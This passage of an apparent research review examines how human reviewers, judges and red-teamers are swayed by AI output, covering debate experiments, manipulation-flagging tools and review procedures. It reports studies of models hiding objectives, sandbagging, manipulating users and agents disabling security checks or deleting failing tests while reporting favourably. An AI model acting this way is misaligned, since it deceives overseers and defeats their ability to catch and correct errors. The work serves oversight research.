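Deciding first can also make a bad guess harder to give up. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong suggestions that fit what they already believe. This might explain why the physicians who decided first did worse at the end of the heart-sound trial. If a recording has only two possible classifications and the AI is always wrong, its answer will match every mistaken first guess and contradict every correct one. Neely's account doesn't establish that this happened, and the analysts in the farm trial did the opposite, giving up most of their stated preferences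 when the agent disagreed.

Deciding first should work best for people who could judge a case alone but wouldn't bother to if the AI's answer were already on the screen. A reviewer checking a ten-line change to a program is often in that position. A reviewer who has to approve a large program that nobody has time to read can't judge it alone, and would probably get more from independent test results, or from seeing arguments for both answers, than from writing down a guess.

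### Telling people that an AI wrote it

The simplest warning is a label saying that a text came from an AI, though this doesn't help readers find flaws in the argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,601 people in which labelling messages did not make them less persuasive.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested source labels on a grading task with a right answer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A list beside the work marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work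 with one correct answer, for which the fair grade was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers deferred to it more if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. They ended up about 1.6 points from the fair grade with the AI label and about 1.4 points with the colleague label. After adjustment for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, the distance was 0.3 points (22%) larger with the AI label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers may see harshness as a sign of competence.

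On average, the teachers rated the AI's ability and fairness below a colleague's in both the harsh and lenient versions, yet they corrected less of the AI's harsh error than of a colleague's. An overseer with a low opinion of AI may therefore still defer to it. The extra deference appeared mainly in teachers who were under 51, held higher degrees or were confident with technology, the very people a developer might otherwise have picked as reviewers. However, the estimates for some of these groups overlapped with those for other teachers.

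The label mattered less than the errors teachers made even when the suggestion carried a colleague's name. When that suggestion was three points wrong, their grades were 1.4 or 1.9 points from the fair grade, although they had the list of correct answers in front of them. No group graded without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of this error was anchoring. The teachers also had little reason to take care, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

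Scepticism looks more useful in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They had measured everyone's attitude to AI beforehand in an apparently unrelated survey. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, education or any other demographic factor.

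But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so this result, like the one on sceptical auditors, is more useful for choosing reviewers than for training them. Making existing reviewers more sceptical might only lead them to reject output indiscriminately, as happened with the course in suspicion.

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to supply a correction whenever they marked one of the AI's figures as wrong. These participants accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't have to supply corrections. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. Requiring an extra step only for rejection makes approving a figure easier than rejecting it, even for someone who has noticed a problem.

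### Tools that flag manipulation

Some newer tools point out manipulative tactics during a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one as an animated dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten manipulative tactics at fixed points in the two conversations. For example, the chatbot praised one hotel but gave only a plain one-sentence description of another nearby that was cheaper and had higher ratings.

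Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the suggestions that came with manipulation. With warnings they could dismiss, this fell to 53.7%. The researchers expected warnings to work best when people had to write a reply before continuing, but those people followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from either figure. Writing the reply may have distracted them from the decision. But each group had only about 30 people, so the two kinds of warning could still be equally effective.

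The warnings changed people's behaviour without measurably raising their awareness of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. A questionnaire afterwards found no significant difference in awareness between groups. Flattery was especially hard to notice. People flagged 4% of flattering messages and accepted the suggestion in 77% of them.

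It is less clear that decisions improved. Choosing the cheaper, better-rated hotel is an improvement. But in the flattery condition, the chatbot complimented the user and then made an ordinary suggestion, and rejecting it because of the compliment is not obviously wise. The 18-point drop combines both kinds of decision and covers only suggestions that came with manipulation. People who learned to refuse those may also have refused some honest suggestions.

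The same experiment tested inoculation, or prebunking, which shows people examples of manipulation beforehand so they can recognise it later. One group read a briefing on the five tactics the chatbot would use, and another read it and then wrote an example of their own. Neither group complied significantly less than people who had no help. Inoculation has worked better in research on misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies with 7,286 people, in which it improved recognition of emotional manipulation but helped people tell true from false only when they were reminded to think about accuracy.

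That research mostly used posts and articles, which readers can judge one at a time. In a long conversation, people have to divide their attention between the briefing and the task, and most of the messages are helpful. Overseers who take a course on manipulative tactics and then spend the afternoon approving requests would face the same difficulty.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, reported a much larger effect. They had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money. The AI had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful belief. About half used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the AI's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on it tagged manipulative replies, and participants could click to see which words were manipulative, how the tactic worked and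 what hidden aim it might serve.

People rated their beliefs from 0 to 100, and the ratings of those with DISARM moved 78% less towards the AI's goal, or about 2 points for every 10 moved by those without it. They also saw the advice as more biased and the AI as less ethical and reliable. However, the experiment measured beliefs and opinions rather than decisions, and some people may have reported less change because the interface had just told them that they were being manipulated. Everyone talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether DISARM would make people equally suspicious of an honest one.

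The larger obstacle to using DISARM in oversight is that its tags came from the manipulating AI. Before each reply, the AI had to write down which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and the interface displayed this. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, with scores of 0.01 to 0.11.

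People judging the more blatant tactics in the AI Watchdog experiment agreed much more, at 0.78. Detection may therefore work for open flattery but fail for subtler methods, which a capable model would have more reason to use. The agent in the farm trial swayed the analysts with honest but one-sided arguments, so a tool that highlights suspicious phrases would have found none.

### What Article 14 asks for

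Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include grading students and many kinds of medical diagnosis, which were the tasks in several of these trials. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Awareness of automation bias is the easiest of these to provide and, on this evidence, the least useful alone. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output critically and still did worse when it contained errors. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the warnings that changed people's choices did not make them more aware. An organisation could give every overseer a short course on automation bias and still have overseers who approve wrong answers. The requirement to understand the system's limits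 is closer to what overseers need, particularly if that understanding covers the case in front of them, as it did with the traffic lights.

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, rightly sets the goal of calibrated trust, in which staff neither dismiss the AI reflexively nor accept its output blindly. It recommends dashboards that explain the AI's output and structured procedures for overriding it. The evidence that explanations help is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, even when these were wrong. In five other studies, with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

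Override procedures can also encourage people to accept AI errors. A hospital might require a written reason whenever a physician rejects the AI's diagnosis, since the decision could harm a patient. If accepting the diagnosis takes one click, accepting it is less work than rejecting it. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had a similar incentive, and they let more errors through when they had to correct them. Requiring a reason for both decisions would at least remove the shortcut, though busy physicians might then copy the AI's explanation into the box.

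## How do human judges and red-teamers fare in scalable oversight experiments?

The physicians and teachers in the experiments above could mostly have done the task without AI, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the overseer can't. Researchers simulate such cases by asking people about stories they haven't read, laws they haven't studied or a language they don't speak. Judges have usually been more accurate when two advocates argued in front of them than when only one did. But when people saw the answers of a model that was right 75% of the time, they ended up about as accurate as the model or slightly worse. Red-teamers choose their own questions, but so far this seems to help them less than seeing evidence that the model doesn't control.

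### The search for superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed experiments to test whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They saw Philip Tetlock's forecasting research as encouraging. Some amateurs in it predicted world events better than many professionals for years, and seemed less prone to cognitive biases. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate, and the benefit was still there one to two years later.

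Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could likewise find, train or assemble "superjudges". They wanted to know whether anyone could pick out good judges without already knowing the right answers, whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another, and which kinds of training help.

To measure how well judges do, the experimenter has to know the right answer while the judge doesn't, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. In 2019, AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. In one informal trial, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the judge sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Training against bias would not have prevented this, but letting the judge ask questions might have, and Irving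 and Askell allowed questions in their next trial.

### One advocate or two

In consultancy, the judge can ask for evidence, but the consultant decides what to show. In debate, the judge still depends on the debaters for all evidence, but each side can reveal what the other left out, so hiding a damaging passage works only if the opponent overlooks it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges chose between two answers to a hard question about a science fiction story they had not read. They heard from either debaters or a consultant, who had the story and could quote short passages that the software marked as genuine. Consultants argued for the right answer half the time.

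With people as the advocates, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40% of the time. In 52% of consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater used the story poorly, which contributed to 46% of the mistakes.

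The judges also gave probabilities, which Michael and colleagues scored like this:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who gives 95% to one answer loses very little if it is right but scores about −4.3 if it is wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. They were right in three-quarters of consultancies, but would have scored better there by answering 50% immediately. The penalty for continuing accounts for only about 0.2 points of their low score, so the main problem was that they were too confident when they were wrong.

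With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so adding a second debater made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time, and they chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which it argued for the wrong one. It also tended to repeat quotes, which made it a weak debater.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate when the debaters were AIs. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants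 made them less accurate. If this holds for people too, debate should become more useful as models get better at arguing.

Much of this success may come from the quotes. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. The researchers point out that if judges couldn't verify the quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The nearest equivalent to verified quotes in overseeing an AI agent is a log that the agent can't edit. A debate about whether the agent's program is safe would be much less reliable if both debaters could only describe the program.

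### Did judges improve with practice?

Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after each debate and held regular sessions to discuss what had gone wrong. But the reported accuracy figures combine early and late debates, so they don't show whether the feedback helped. Some of the mistakes look easy to fix. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or just after changing sides, before anyone could reply. A rule requiring one more round would prevent these early stops without any training.

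The judges differed in ability. Two were right in all the human debates they judged, 36 in total, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. However, 12 of the 19 participants belonged to a university debating team and six were members of the research team, so ordinary raters might do worse and have more to gain from training.

Khan and colleagues came closer to testing whether good judges can be selected. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Irving and Askell had asked for this kind of filter, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But the nine people who were dropped did not judge the final debates, so nobody knows whether the filter kept the better judges. The researchers also stopped giving feedback after the initial training, to limit learning during the experiment.

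The experiment tested whether the order of the two answers affected judges' accuracy. With a transcript to read, human judges were about equally accurate whichever answer came first, while some AI judges were strongly affected. People were more sensitive to the order when they had no transcript and were mostly guessing. These results are mildly reassuring, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a debater puts its strongest quote first or last.

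### Judges who start out wrong

Judges who had never seen the stories almost always began close to 50–50. Michael and colleagues warn that they did not test people with strong views or confirmation bias. An overseer who has worked with a model for months will usually have an opinion about whether it is reliable.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to give a wrong answer to a question about American policy towards them. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then chose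 again. The researchers collected 507 judgments across five versions of the experiment.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell slightly from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. But the debate group started lower, which may make debate look better than it is. If those judges had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, so roughly half of the gain could have come from that alone. The final scores were 9 points apart, which could easily be due to chance with only about 80 to 90 judges in each group.

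| Experiment | Advocates | Could judges verify quotes? | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The last row has the strongest debaters and the least accurate judges. The missing quotes may not explain the lower accuracy, because the questions and participants also differed. Still, the result fits the worry about debates in which judges have nothing solid to check.

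Pooling several judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than having the judges talk to one another. When Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When judges discussed a debate with one another, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. In an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, pooling up to six verdicts the same way raised accuracy from 88% to as much as 98%. Developers could therefore get better verdicts by adding a few judges who don't consult one another, provided the judges don't all make the same mistake.

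### What if the judge just agreed with the model?

In these experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been right 50% of the time. In ordinary use, models choose their own answers and are usually right more than half of the time. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge who reaches 88% accuracy with the help of a debate makes more mistakes than one who accepts everything the model says. Oversight protocols should therefore be compared with simply accepting the model's answers.

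In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who answered hard questions with a chatbot's help were right more often than either people or the chatbot alone. This seemed to show that people could do better than simply deferring to the chatbot. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations did not go with better answers. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. On reading comprehension, the number of messages made no difference.

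Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. If the chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly and the person knows the answers to a random 20%, together they will be right 76% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), even if the person never catches an error by questioning the chatbot. This advantage over the chatbot alone disappears once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

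The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. People probably send more messages about questions they find hard, and they are more likely to get those questions wrong anyway, so the extra messages may not have done any harm.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could catch a model's errors without already knowing the answers. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question first alone and then again after chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

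Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model. The model gave each of the 192 participants one wrong answer, and 72 of them still answered that question correctly. But overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also answered incorrectly in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right.

The researchers read the 72 successful conversations. In 20, the model switched to the right answer and did not contradict itself afterward. Another 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or luck. In the remaining 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Questioning worked as oversight is meant to in about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that even this may not last, because a more capable model could keep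 its answers consistent.

Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the chat, which is close to a one-round debate. It made them less inclined to follow the model. The researchers measured this in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On average, the log-odds people gave to the model's answer rose by 1.07 in this group and 1.60 in the other. A rise of 1.07 would take someone from 50% to 74%, and a rise of 1.60 would take them from 50% to 83%. Someone who knew only that the model was right three times in four should have stopped at 75%.

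Seeing both arguments also made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but people did not improve significantly more with the arguments than without them. Only a quarter of the questions could show the benefit, which makes it hard to detect in the overall results.

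People gave less accurate probabilities when they saw the arguments than when they did not. Their average Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). The people who saw no arguments trusted the model more confidently, and it was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have worsened their scores.

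Offering a £6 bonus had no detectable effect. Half of the participants knew they could earn it if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. No one did, though one person came very close. The experiment also offers a little evidence on how to select judges. People who were better with numbers were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), but scores on a test of how readily people question their first answer did not predict accuracy.

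### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Seven minutes with a chatbot is a weak test of what a careful overseer could do. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a shorter version of the task. Each worked through 48 questions on the same kinds of subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online without other AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

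The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Among the first 67 people, those who had the list did significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the other 39, who were paid $15 extra for each right answer and had clearer instructions. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert.

People in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, including claims that did not settle the question.

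Some of this could happen to someone who reasons well. Suppose a wrong answer rests on five claims, one of them false, while a right answer rests on five true ones. A reviewer who is 75% confident checks three claims and finds that all of them are true. If the answer were wrong, the chance of missing the false claim would be 2 in 5, so the reviewer's confidence should rise:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.88

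But in the other three of the five cases, the reviewer would find the false claim and reject the answer. Across many wrong answers, good research should therefore lower average confidence. In this study confidence rose, so either people misread what they found or the web pages they chose were misleading. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because it didn't randomly assign anyone to do the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer.

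The researchers also tested ten people who had no AI help and were not randomly assigned. This group averaged 73%, the same as the people with the list, but its scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the main groups, and about twice what luck alone would produce over 48 questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

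Seeing the model's answer may pull the accuracy of both weak and strong judges towards the model's own. This would help weak judges, but strong judges would lose their advantage. If this holds up in a larger experiment, developers searching for superjudges should test candidates before they see any AI's answer.

These results are weak evidence about experts, since only 16 of the 116 people in the second study reported medical experience and 10 reported legal experience. The models also date from 2023. Newer ones make fewer mistakes but argue better for those they make. In the published version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) limit their negative findings to the simple protocols they tested and say that these findings reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

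### Which kinds of help lead raters to over-rely on AI?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of AI help for human raters checking whether statements written by an AI were factually correct. Help from an AI assistant made the raters more accurate, but they relied on it too heavily when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and the evidence it had found.

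This fits the results from debate, where judges did well when they could see genuine quotes. Raters shown evidence can assess it themselves instead of mostly just accepting or rejecting a verdict. But an assistant that picks the search results still chooses what the rater sees, so it would need to be independent of the model under review, or at least unable to tell which result that model would prefer.

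The same researchers also tried dividing the work, using the AI's rating when it was confident and a person's rating when it was not. This was more accurate than using either for everything. The approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. It also leaves people with the hardest cases, where they most need good evidence.

### Does choosing the questions protect red-teamers?

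Experiments with judges give some reason to doubt that red-teamers can reduce the problem of selective evidence by asking about what a model leaves out. Khan and colleagues let some judges question the debaters after each round, and these judges were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence.

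People can learn to ask better questions, although nobody has measured how much this helps. In feedback sessions, the judges who worked with Michael and colleagues found that asking a consultant for evidence against its own answer might not work, since a dishonest consultant could say there was none. They did better when they asked to see more of particular lines, or asked about parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, even parts picked at random. A red-teamer can similarly choose some tests at random instead of following up on the model's last reply.

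*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on people investigating a suspect model. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the AI systems that grade its answers, even odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained.

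Three of the teams could search the training data and examine the model's internal workings, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it. Because only one team lacked the extra access, the comparison can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, because training data and internal workings are not material the model wrote for its investigators.

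In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared several models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell these models from honest ones, even though it examined the models' internals and trained them further. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

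Red-teamers may also stop searching too early. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an image are more likely to miss a second, an effect known as satisfaction of search. When Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays in a 1990 study, radiologists detected fewer of the abnormalities that were already there. A red-teamer who has just found a striking failure to report could easily do the same. A model might even benefit from having a minor fault that is easy to find, if red-teamers then miss a more serious one. This is an inference from medicine that the auditing experiments did not test.

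Marks and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues did not test framing or order effects in red-teamers either. They measured whether teams reached the right conclusion, but did not randomly vary the order or wording of what the models told them. It is therefore unknown whether a reassuring first reply leads red-teamers to ask easier questions, or whether calling a behaviour a "limitation" instead of a "failure" makes them less likely to report it. Training red-teamers to resist such effects is also untested.

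## Which review procedures limit the model's influence, and how can resistance be measured?

Besides training reviewers, a developer can control what they see and when. Forensic laboratories have worked on this for years, because their examiners often learn whom the police suspect before studying the evidence. Some of the laboratories' procedures carry over to AI oversight. A developer who adopts one must then measure how much the model still sways reviewers, which requires a different kind of test from the usual count of right answers.

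### Evidence first, the model's account second

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene, which may be smudged or partial, with a print from a suspect. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's print knows which features to look for and may find them in the smudges. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time, which is irrelevant to whether two prints match. In tests, experts reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when the background information changed. Dror adds that knowing about a bias doesn't stop it, and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger.

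The remedy is linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure also limits how far examiners may change their first analysis, and they should document any changes. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that orders all the information the examiner needs, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing.

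For the agent that fixed a bug but switched off a security check, a reviewer would first read the task and the list of changed files, and write down what changed. They would then read the agent's report, and finally its recommendation, so they would note the missing check before reading the agent's description of it. This is easier than deciding first, because someone who can't judge a whole program can often still record that a check is gone. It also leaves a record of what each reviewer revised after reading the report.

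Two experiments with AI suggest why the order matters. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more like the criminal's when the software had supposedly given it a high similarity score, although the scores were assigned at random. If a similarity score can change how alike two faces look, rechecking the faces afterwards may not undo its effect.

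In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated advertisements. One reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with an AI's findings on screen, but in only 19% two weeks later with the findings hidden. This is only one person, and some of the extra marks may have been real errors that the reviewer missed without help. One reviewer's attention also faded when the findings were hidden, so showing them late is probably better than never showing them.

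*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) builds this sequence into a tool for reviewing clinical AI. Reviewers first decide whether the AI made an error, using only the evidence available at that moment, and can write their own correction. The tool then unlocks the later steps, including corrections drafted by a model. This work supports the reasoning behind unmasking more than the procedure itself, since neither experiment measured whether a fixed sequence led to more correct verdicts.

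Reviewers can also commit to their criteria in advance. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, summarises a review of 38 studies on reducing race, gender and age bias. The review found that changing the decision process worked more reliably than asking people to correct themselves, though most studies measured only immediate effects. In hiring, deciding beforehand how much each criterion should count reduced gender discrimination. An analyst in the farm trial could have written down what "productivity" should mean before opening the agent.

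### Different orders for different reviewers

In the belief-adjustment model, a reader of the report on the bug fix ended with a belief of 0.375 when the fix came first and 0.625 when it came last. If an agent always put the fix last, every reviewer would end at 0.625 and approve. If half of the reviewers saw the opposite order, that half would reject, and the average belief across all reviewers would be 0.5 whichever order the agent chose.

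That average may be wrong. The disagreement is more useful because it shows the developer that the verdict depends on the presentation and needs a closer look. The developer would have seen a unanimous panel if only the first order had been used.

With a panel of four reviewers, it is better to give two of them each order and randomise only who gets which. If a separate coin toss decided each reviewer's order, all four would get the same order one time in eight. Software can reorder test results or lists of changes, but not an argument in which each paragraph depends on the last.

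### Raw records and divided evidence

Reordering a summary doesn't restore what the model left out of it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed an immigration dataset that 42 teams of human researchers had also studied. The agents' reports reached opposing conclusions, yet 78% of them passed review by a majority of human experts. Most had no clear flaw. A reader couldn't tell from a final report how many other defensible analyses would have reached a different conclusion.

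The paper proposes having agents run and log many plausible analyses, then calculating the probability that one of them would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Among the human teams' analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%, nearly three times the share expected if results had not influenced the choice of method. A reviewer can use the log to check whether a conclusion holds under most methods or only under the one the agent chose.

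Reviewers with access to the underlying material can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others misread evidence that did expose it. Reviewers need to identify and examine the record that would look different if the work were faulty.

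Developers can also divide the evidence, giving one reviewer the code, another the test log and a third the agent's report. A reviewer who never reads the report can't be swayed by its wording. But some faults appear only when someone puts the pieces together. If the agent deleted a failing test, the log will look clean and the code may look tidy, so one person still has to compare the two.

### Why extra reviewers can add so little

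Asking more people to read the same report seems like an obvious safeguard. How much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. For n reviewers:

variance of their mean error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If each of n reviewers has error variance σ² and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the summed errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing this by n² gives the variance of the mean error. With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.6, that is (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.68 of one reviewer's variance.

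| Reviewers | Variance left if errors are independent | Variance left if errors correlate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 60% |

Five of these reviewers are worth about one and a half independent ones, and no number of them can bring the variance below 60%.

Averaging reviewers' estimates doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose a program has 240 defects, but the agent's note lowers the average estimate to 180, and individual estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 50. One reviewer's typical error (the root mean square) is 78 defects. Averaging five reviewers' estimates lowers it to 73 if their errors are correlated and to 64 if they are independent. With unlimited independent reviewers, the error would still be 60, which is the bias from the note.

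AI reviewers can share mistakes too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and recorded which ones each system caught. The correlation between the errors caught by two differently built systems that shared a prompt was 0.48. For two of the best systems, which had different designs, it was 0.27 overall and only about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore change the instructions and the design, not just run another copy.

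*Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies a way to use an AI's judgment without letting it influence the first human. The person and the AI judge separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If all three are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the final verdict is right 78% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.784

If this arrangement were used for oversight, the AI would have to be a separate checker, because an agent's opinion of its own work is hardly independent.

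### What the procedures leave in place

Under all of these procedures, the model still writes the content. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-written research, partly because of training on human feedback, is likely to contain errors that reviewers don't catch and that may not resemble the mistakes people make. Changing the order of review won't help if a false claim convinces every reader.

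The procedures also take time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A blind first reading would add to that delay, so where possible it would be safer to pause the agent first and unmask the evidence afterwards.

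Volume is another constraint. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. If an incident produced 5,000 cases that needed human review, they would take 100 weeks at that rate, or 200 if each case had two reviewers and no one was hired. Careful procedures are feasible for the few cases that reach people now, but they can't catch a fault that the filter has already discarded.

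### Measuring influence and discernment separately

A developer can measure influence with the flip rate, as in the farm trial, and compare the rate with and without a new procedure. But a reviewer who ignores the agent completely has a flip rate of zero, even if the agent's arguments are usually good. The developer therefore also needs a measure that rewards reviewers for accepting sound work.

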